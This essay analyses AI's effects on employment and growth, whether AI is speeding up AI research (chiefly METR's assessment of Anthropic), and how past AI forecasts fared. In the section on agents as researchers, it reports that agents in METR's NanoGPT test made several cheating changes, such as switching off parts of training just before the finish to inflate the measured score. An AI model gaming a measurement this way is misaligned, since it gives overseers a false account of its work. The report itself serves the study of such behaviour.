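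The effect on employment is harder to judge. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in a Stanford update on young workers, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and both changes hit junior staff in the same occupations. The evidence is less contested on the claim that opens the update's title, "No Widespread Displacement". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts the credible views on AI and jobs into three groups and traces their disagreement to factors that are hard to predict, including how well AI can substitute for human labour and how quickly workers and firms adapt.

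Adoption by firms, profits and the use of new software have not changed dramatically. A rise of three points in six months is fast for a new technology but not unprecedented.

### The dispute over explosive growth

Income per person in the world's leading economy has never had a trend growth rate above 3% a year, according to Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher who in 2023 collected the arguments against explosive growth. At 3%, income doubles in about 23 years. Forecasters who speak of explosive growth often mean about 30% a year, which doubles output in less than three years.

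The case for accelerating growth starts from the limited supply of workers. A country can invest its income in more machines, but it cannot buy more people, and extra machines are of little use without workers to run them. If AI systems could do all the work, investment would buy labour too. More output would pay for more AI labour, which would produce more output, and some of that labour would look for ideas that make the rest more productive. Ramani and Wang accept that some economic models predict accelerating growth under these conditions.

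They object that "all the work" is a very demanding condition. They imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If each takes half the labour and AI makes writing 100 times faster, the formula above gives an economy only about twice as large. People still want buildings, and essays can't replace them. As writing gets cheap, construction takes a growing share of spending and determines how fast the whole economy can grow. Similarly, televisions and food have become cheap, while health care and education, which depend on human labour, have become expensive. The same applies to research that needs someone to move liquids between test tubes as well as read papers.

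Both sides can use the same equation and disagree about one number in it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between the output of earlier stages of software production and the human effort at the next stage. If AI multiplies the first input by A while the human effort stays the same, output rises by a factor of

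(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and θ is the initial weight of the input that AI increases. The next table sets θ at 0.6.

| Elasticity σ | AI's input rises 10-fold | 100-fold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | no limit |
| 2 | 5.3 | 41 | no limit |

With an elasticity below 1, even unlimited AI output produces a limited gain, and at 0.25 nearly all of the gain comes from the first few doublings. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. (An elasticity of 1 needs separate treatment, because ρ is then zero, and the factor is A^θ.)

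The estimate of 0.25 supports the sceptics' view for the tools people had between 2022 and 2026, in the industry where AI was most advanced. It is a weaker guide to a future in which AI also does the reviewing, because gains are capped only while some essential task still needs a person. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the gain at a stage is in principle unlimited once AI's work there needs no human review. Those who expect explosive growth think AI and robots will eventually take over the remaining tasks too. The sceptics think some of these tasks, such as building houses, treating patients or running experiments, will be hard to automate for a long time. If releases and the use of new software begin to rise as fast as commits, that will be early evidence that human work is becoming less of a bottleneck, at least in software.

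## AI systems that speed up AI research

Explosive progress in AI might require only machines that can do AI research, most of which happens on computers, whereas explosive growth across the economy would require machines that can build houses and treat patients. A better model can write more of the code, run more of the experiments and suggest more of the ideas that go into the next model. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress will accelerate, and forecasts that extend the old trend will be too low. If the loop is weak, AI may give research a one-time speedup, or only help people keep up the old pace as ideas get harder to find.

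### A simple model of the loop

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research and its supply of chips stays fixed. The company can still progress by making its software more efficient. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

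2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1.4, a doubling needs 1.64 times the work of the previous one and takes 0.82 times as long. At r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times the work and takes 1.35 times as long. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 20 months | 27 years |
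| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 2.7 months | 2.4 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 0.7, AI still keeps improving, but more and more slowly. At r = 1.4, infinitely many doublings would fit into 33 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, and the formula can't be used to predict how much efficiency would rise first.

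The forecast depends on whether r is above or below 1, which is hard to measure. If total research effort doubled every year, Tadepalli's estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (1.5 to 7.5) would imply an r of 1.3 (0.6 to 2.9). But developers were also using more compute every year, and some of the efficiency gains came from larger experiments. With a fixed supply of chips, r would probably be lower.

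### What weakens the loop

People still do part of the research, and this limits how much each better model can add. Suppose AI does 90% of the work ten times faster than people would. The bottleneck formula in the previous section shows that research then goes 5.3 times faster. If the AI's speed doubles, research goes 6.9 times faster, a gain of 31%, compared with 100% under full automation. The loop gets stronger mainly when AI takes over more of the remaining tasks, such as deciding which questions are worth an expensive experiment.

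Experiments need chips as well as researchers. Suppose research effort is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and the compute available for experiments, which weights them equally. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips then raises effort by only 41%, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. At r = 1.4, that is 1.16 times as long, so progress slows down, whereas it sped up in the simple model. Progress speeds up only if r is above 2. Limited compute slows progress less if more efficient algorithms also let researchers run the same experiments on less compute.

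The benefits of some algorithms appear only in large training runs. Tom Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that if much algorithmic progress is of this kind, it could slow down a lot once developers stop increasing the scale of training. The transformer is some evidence for this, since its advantage grew with compute. No company has tested the idea by freezing its training compute and letting AI do the research.

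### Agents as researchers

METR has measured how far agents get in AI research without people. Its "expenditure horizon" is the amount of spending at which an agent becomes more expensive than human researchers. METR calculated it for NanoGPT, a project in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Individual models reached horizons in the low thousands of dollars, according to The Decoder, while the human effort behind the project was worth about $250,000.

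METR concluded that agents working alone had barely contributed to progress on NanoGPT. GPT-5.5 found one clever low-level optimisation, but most of the agents' other changes only adjusted settings. Several changes were cheats, such as switching off parts of the training just before the finish, which improved the measured result but would be useless in practice. METR tested five models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so its conclusion doesn't cover the systems developers relied on in the second half of 2026. It also doesn't cover the benefit of agents that assist a researcher.

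Estimates of that benefit often start from the amount of code engineers write. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked what an eightfold increase would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. All of his economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

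If labour and experiments matter equally to AI research, doubling researchers' output raises research effort 1.4-fold. If better software also normally accounts for half of all AI progress, total progress becomes only 1.2 times faster. This fits what several close observers believed. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, wrote that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

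Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. He based this partly on OpenAI's data on its own research tasks.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw the scores of unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

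METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research gets harder over time and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to increase a great deal. Most of those who worked on the project came to believe the twofold figure, though the team still disagreed.

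Press accounts give different ranges for the acceleration because METR reported more than one. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3-fold or threefold. That range is a judgement based on all the evidence, and Mowshowitz wrongly calls it a confidence interval. The statistical interval is for a narrower measurement, the growth of Anthropic's capability index, which has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny also reports that METR's other analyses of the data put the index's speedup between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

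Anthropic calculates its internal ECI with Epoch's method but adds internal benchmarks, as a consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch explains in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. METR's version includes three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15.

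METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but compute that grows at the old rate can explain only progress at the old rate. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025. They can't explain why it has lasted, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

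METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 by itself. If the true acceleration is only 1.3-fold, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.24, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected. If it is threefold, the figure is 2.6. The estimate of AI's effect therefore depends more on the size of the acceleration than on the percentage, and METR is very uncertain about both.

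Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. Even a reader who saw all the evidence might reach a different conclusion.

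METR says its estimate may be too high because the index focuses on tasks that a computer can check, because causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates have recently risen further and because the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew.

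### Other ways to read the index

The slope of the index depends on which models an analyst includes. When METR added models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4-fold, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. In the first case, part of Anthropic's acceleration would be an artefact, but in the second, its own series could be the better guide to real progress.

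In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fit quite well with a single jump in scores when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The larger model size could explain the jump without the feedback loop. The faster growth would still need explaining, but 1.63 is a smaller effect than 1.9. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump with no change of slope. Mowshowitz adds that this view would be defensible based on the released models alone, but that the unreleased models' scores contradict it.

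Epoch AI's public index showed no second acceleration by September 2026. Epoch links the first acceleration to reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it includes models from before and after that change. Slower progress early in that period could have lowered the baseline and made the following year look more exceptional than it was.

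The public index and METR's result are compatible. Epoch tests publicly available models and tracks the best score from any company, so it can't detect progress in models that a company hasn't released. Also, if Anthropic started behind and caught up, its own scores would rise faster than the best score from any company. The difference between the two results should shrink as Anthropic releases the three newest models or better ones. If those models' scores on the public index stay on the old trend line, the case for a twofold acceleration will be much weaker.

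### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic publishes a system card, a technical document, with each new model. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5-fold, according to Mowshowitz, and the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7-fold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

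| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| Anthropic's index with unreleased models (METR) | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways (METR) | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with all developers' models (METR) | 1.4 |
| Slope after a one-off jump (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted (METR) | about 2, perhaps nearer 1.3 or 3 |

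The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 is weak evidence of a trend, because the same company calculates the index each time from mostly the same models. A few strong new models at the end of a series can raise the estimate even if the underlying pace hasn't changed since the last card. The cards can show that Anthropic's own measurements point towards acceleration, but not what is causing it. Anthropic has published the index only as a plot.

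Anthropic's risk reports disclosed less. In August, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

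The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic chose a factor of two as its dividing line. Under the safety policy that took effect in July, the company will count progress as dramatically accelerated if capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thinks they may already have crossed the early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, interprets the evidence as showing that Anthropic has now passed the line. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it.

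The company has competing incentives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but crossing the line commits it to stricter security and monitoring. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier risk report, from February, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion and that its staff survey provided little evidence about the risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

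Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to the November study by saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He defended the redactions as a trade-off, since the details could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis and its position relative to the threshold (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That report could show whether Anthropic thinks the threshold has been crossed, but it would add less to the evidence on causes if the company again withheld the data that METR found most useful.

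### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' output by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both growing compute and better software, and compute growth has not sped up, so software has to account for the whole speedup. She estimates that software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Better software depends on experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup. Allowing for some uncertainty about the overall speedup and its causes, she uses a range of two to three for software, which gives a four- to ninefold increase in labour.

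The result depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. The figures below assume that software normally accounts for half of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Increase in researchers' output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6-fold |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8-fold |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25-fold |

Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. To keep up the new pace, AI has to multiply researchers' output by more each month, and she estimates that after several months it would have to multiply it by perhaps ten. This would be like giving each researcher ten days of work time per calendar day. Having ten times as many employees would achieve less, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

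Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff believe. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up. The agreement is also less impressive because the range in the table is so wide that almost any answer between 3 and 25 would fit.

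A tenfold increase is hard to reconcile with the results of the NanoGPT test. One possible explanation is that AI can speed up research without doing it autonomously. In interviews, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. An agent that can't choose a good research direction may still save most of the time it takes to pursue one. The NanoGPT test also used older models, which may explain part of the difference. But if assistance explains the acceleration, research still depends on people, and its pace can't keep doubling unless it depends on them less.

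### From a faster pace to an accelerating one

A company can double its pace of progress once and then stay at the new pace. Davidson separates this one-time speedup from continued acceleration by dividing the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He asks whether the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with a fixed amount of compute.

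METR's study changed his mind most about the first step, from capability to useful labour, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour. It changed his view of the third step, from effort to progress, only a little. Some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came because progress had become easier, so a given amount of effort now produces somewhat more progress than he thought. He argues that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should revise their view of the third step more, because they must conclude that the same human effort produced faster progress. The argument is sound if the acceleration is real, but someone who thinks the index exaggerates it needn't revise their view of either step.

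The second step is the most uncertain. Some economists think extra labour adds almost nothing when compute is scarce. If labour has doubled the pace while compute kept growing at the same rate, that extreme view is wrong, but Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. The elasticity of substitution formula that the previous section applied to software production shows how this could happen. Here labour and experiments have equal weight, and the supply of chips is fixed.

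| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

An acceleration of 1.9 requires software to progress about 2.8 times as fast. This is impossible with an elasticity of 0.5, but it takes a little under 20 times the labour with an elasticity of 0.7 and about eight times with an elasticity of 1. The observed acceleration is therefore compatible with both of the higher values, and one year of faster progress isn't enough to distinguish between them. Another tenfold increase in labour would again multiply effort by 3.2 if the elasticity is 1, but would raise it by at most about 60% if the elasticity is 0.7, and the feedback loop would then soon weaken.

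METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Davidson counts this as some evidence that progress doesn't depend on ever larger training runs. METR isn't confident in the finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. The finding also doesn't cover the case that the simple model describes, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout.

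Cotra takes the possibility of compounding more seriously than Davidson does. If AI now makes researchers ten times as productive and each new model raises that figure, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports a slower projection by Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's data on the share of its research that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both projections assume that the last tasks to be automated will be no harder than the first.

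If Anthropic holds its present pace for three years, it will make about six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again in both the second and third years, it will make 14 years' worth (2 + 4 + 8). The first forecast assumes that the one change of pace METR has measured will last. The second also assumes that the change will repeat, and the public evidence for that is a few recent growth rates that METR says have risen further.

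Davidson thinks the evidence for continuing acceleration is real but not overwhelming, and that progress may or may not keep accelerating. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

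## How past forecasts fared

Many forecasts of AI progress from 2020 onwards can now be checked, though nobody can yet check whether AI research will keep accelerating. Forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly too low. Some forecasts of general AI and of AI's effects on work were too early, and the deadlines for the boldest have not yet passed.

### Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2025

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI models would reach on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the contest problems in MATH, one of the four benchmarks. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and over 50% by 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual score in June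 2022 was 50.3%. On the multiple-choice exams of MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Models also improved somewhat faster than predicted at recognising videos, but more slowly than predicted at resisting images altered to fool them.

The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, came out on the day the forecasts fell due. Had it come out a day later, the best score for June 2022 would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. But the score forecast for 2025 would still have arrived about three years early. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the 2026 score. They gave only about a 25% chance that any model would beat 50.3% by then.

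Some forecasters did better after that surprise. In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts for the following June on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. For MATH, he listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and thought they might add about 14 points. The gain was about 18. He underestimated it partly because he had forgotten that larger models also train on more text. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that both benchmark results still fell near the middle of his predicted range. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit predictions, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result.

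In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI developments that later occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
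| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

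Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. This counts against dismissing extrapolation as naive. However, an algorithm that predicted no change also did well, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, though it would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

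By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had adjusted to the faster pace. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 of them to forecast 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts, with the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

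| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
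| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, though some were too high and others too low. The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because its starting value dated from August 2024. Revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by December, but even tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

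### One wrong growth rate in "biological anchors"

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was a much longer extrapolation, meant to estimate when AI would transform the world as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that she started from how much computation the human brain does and estimated how much it would take to train a neural network of similar power. She combined several such estimates, or anchors. One was the total computation in all animal brains over evolution, about 10^45 operations, which is also the upper limit in Erdil's calculation. She then projected when developers could afford the computation needed, and her median date was in the early 2050s.

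Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, published on Astral Codex Ten, reassessed Cotra's report. The key quantity is effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch's data. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Her main mistake was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the later estimate was 200%.

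Suppose transformative AI requires a trillion times the effective compute of 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes about 12. Correcting only the efficiency rate gives growth of 8.3-fold a year and about 13 years. Cotra's model was more complicated, but changing a single rate could also move its answer by a decade or more. She based her efficiency rate mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, and then adjusted the rate downwards. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

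John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of 2030. Alexander is only partly right to take this as a sign that the method was sound, because the new data test how fast effective compute grows, not how much of it transformative AI requires. The amount required is still a guess, and 2030 has not arrived.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that the original answer reflected what seemed respectable in 2020. The reader argued that if Cotra had used a higher efficiency rate, she might have changed some other assumption to keep the date reasonable. Alexander answered that she had only one suitable study to work from. The reader pointed out that when Cotra later brought her date forward to 2040, she made about five changes, none of them a simple increase in that rate. The model clearly had enough adjustable assumptions to support quite different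 dates, though this doesn't prove bias.

### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

Kokotajlo was already known for a 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, praises that post in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* but lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports in mid-2024 and AI victories over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda, which did not happen.

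In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed 13 months ahead would take 20 months. The team later put the pace nearer 75%.

The score depends on how the graders average. Across all 15 predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. But seven of the predictions concerned compute, which grew mostly on schedule, so the team preferred to average by category. The score for a single measure can also depend on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in the team's forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

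The scenario forecast that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than forecast.

The worst result was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most for the rest of the scenario. One of the graders wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the team had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Anthropic has already passed that level if METR is right that the company's models were improving about twice as fast by October, but not if the true figure is at the low end of METR's estimates.

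At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The team expects slower growth in compute and staff, which delayed the 65% dates by up to a year in its own model. All these calculations change only the timing of the scenario's events and assume that their order is right. The grades for 2025 can't show whether that order is right, because the most dramatic events come later.

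### Forecasts for 2026

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders somewhat overestimated it. Todd also scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued that general AI might well arrive by 2030, and the numbers he gave for 2026 were mostly on track or too low.

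Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The next table gives some of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026, along with two that Todd made as a panel member and one that Cotra published in January.

| Who and when | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
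| Median expert, November–December 2025 | 14% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon of 24 hours | about 12 hours in February, at least 16 by May |
| Median expert, April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May |
| Todd | $225 billion in annualised revenue for leading AI companies | open, possibly too high |

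The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the 33% programming result, but it is less impressive than it looks. A reader points out that the test had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, so the experts' forecasts were probably still too low.

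The time-horizon forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and that METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview doubled it on 8 May.

Cotra revised her forecast almost as quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she calls her forecast of 24 hours much too conservative and guesses that the true horizon will pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Her two numbers roughly match the two trends in METR's data. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, the 196-day doubling time since 2019 gives about 22 hours by the end of 2026, and the 89-day doubling time since 2024 gives about 120. She had given too little weight to the recent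 trend. METR can't reliably measure horizons that long, so it may never be clear whether either number was right.

Todd made the same mistake. He often chose a value halfway between the older trend and the faster one, and progress then stayed on the faster one. He also misread low scores, taking small gains in percentage points for slow progress. On the S-shaped curve that relates ability to benchmark scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement in ability as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as much as going from 10% to 12%.

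Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a similar result by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated it. Cotra had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she first counts that prediction as wrong and then finds the case more ambiguous.

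Predictions that progress would soon flatten did badly too, including the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's horizons.

Todd published his comparison in October, before the December forecasts came due. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as the actual figure passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. The superforecasters' revenue forecast, for example, was proved wrong in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $90 billion. Grading forecasts early will therefore turn up more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions. This bias is too small to explain the gaps in mathematics, but it could change the conclusion about revenue.

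### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Todd thinks people would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. He calls these promises only a little too optimistic, but 18 months is three times as long as promised. If the same factor applied to a leader's forecast of general AI in three years, it would arrive in three to nine years.

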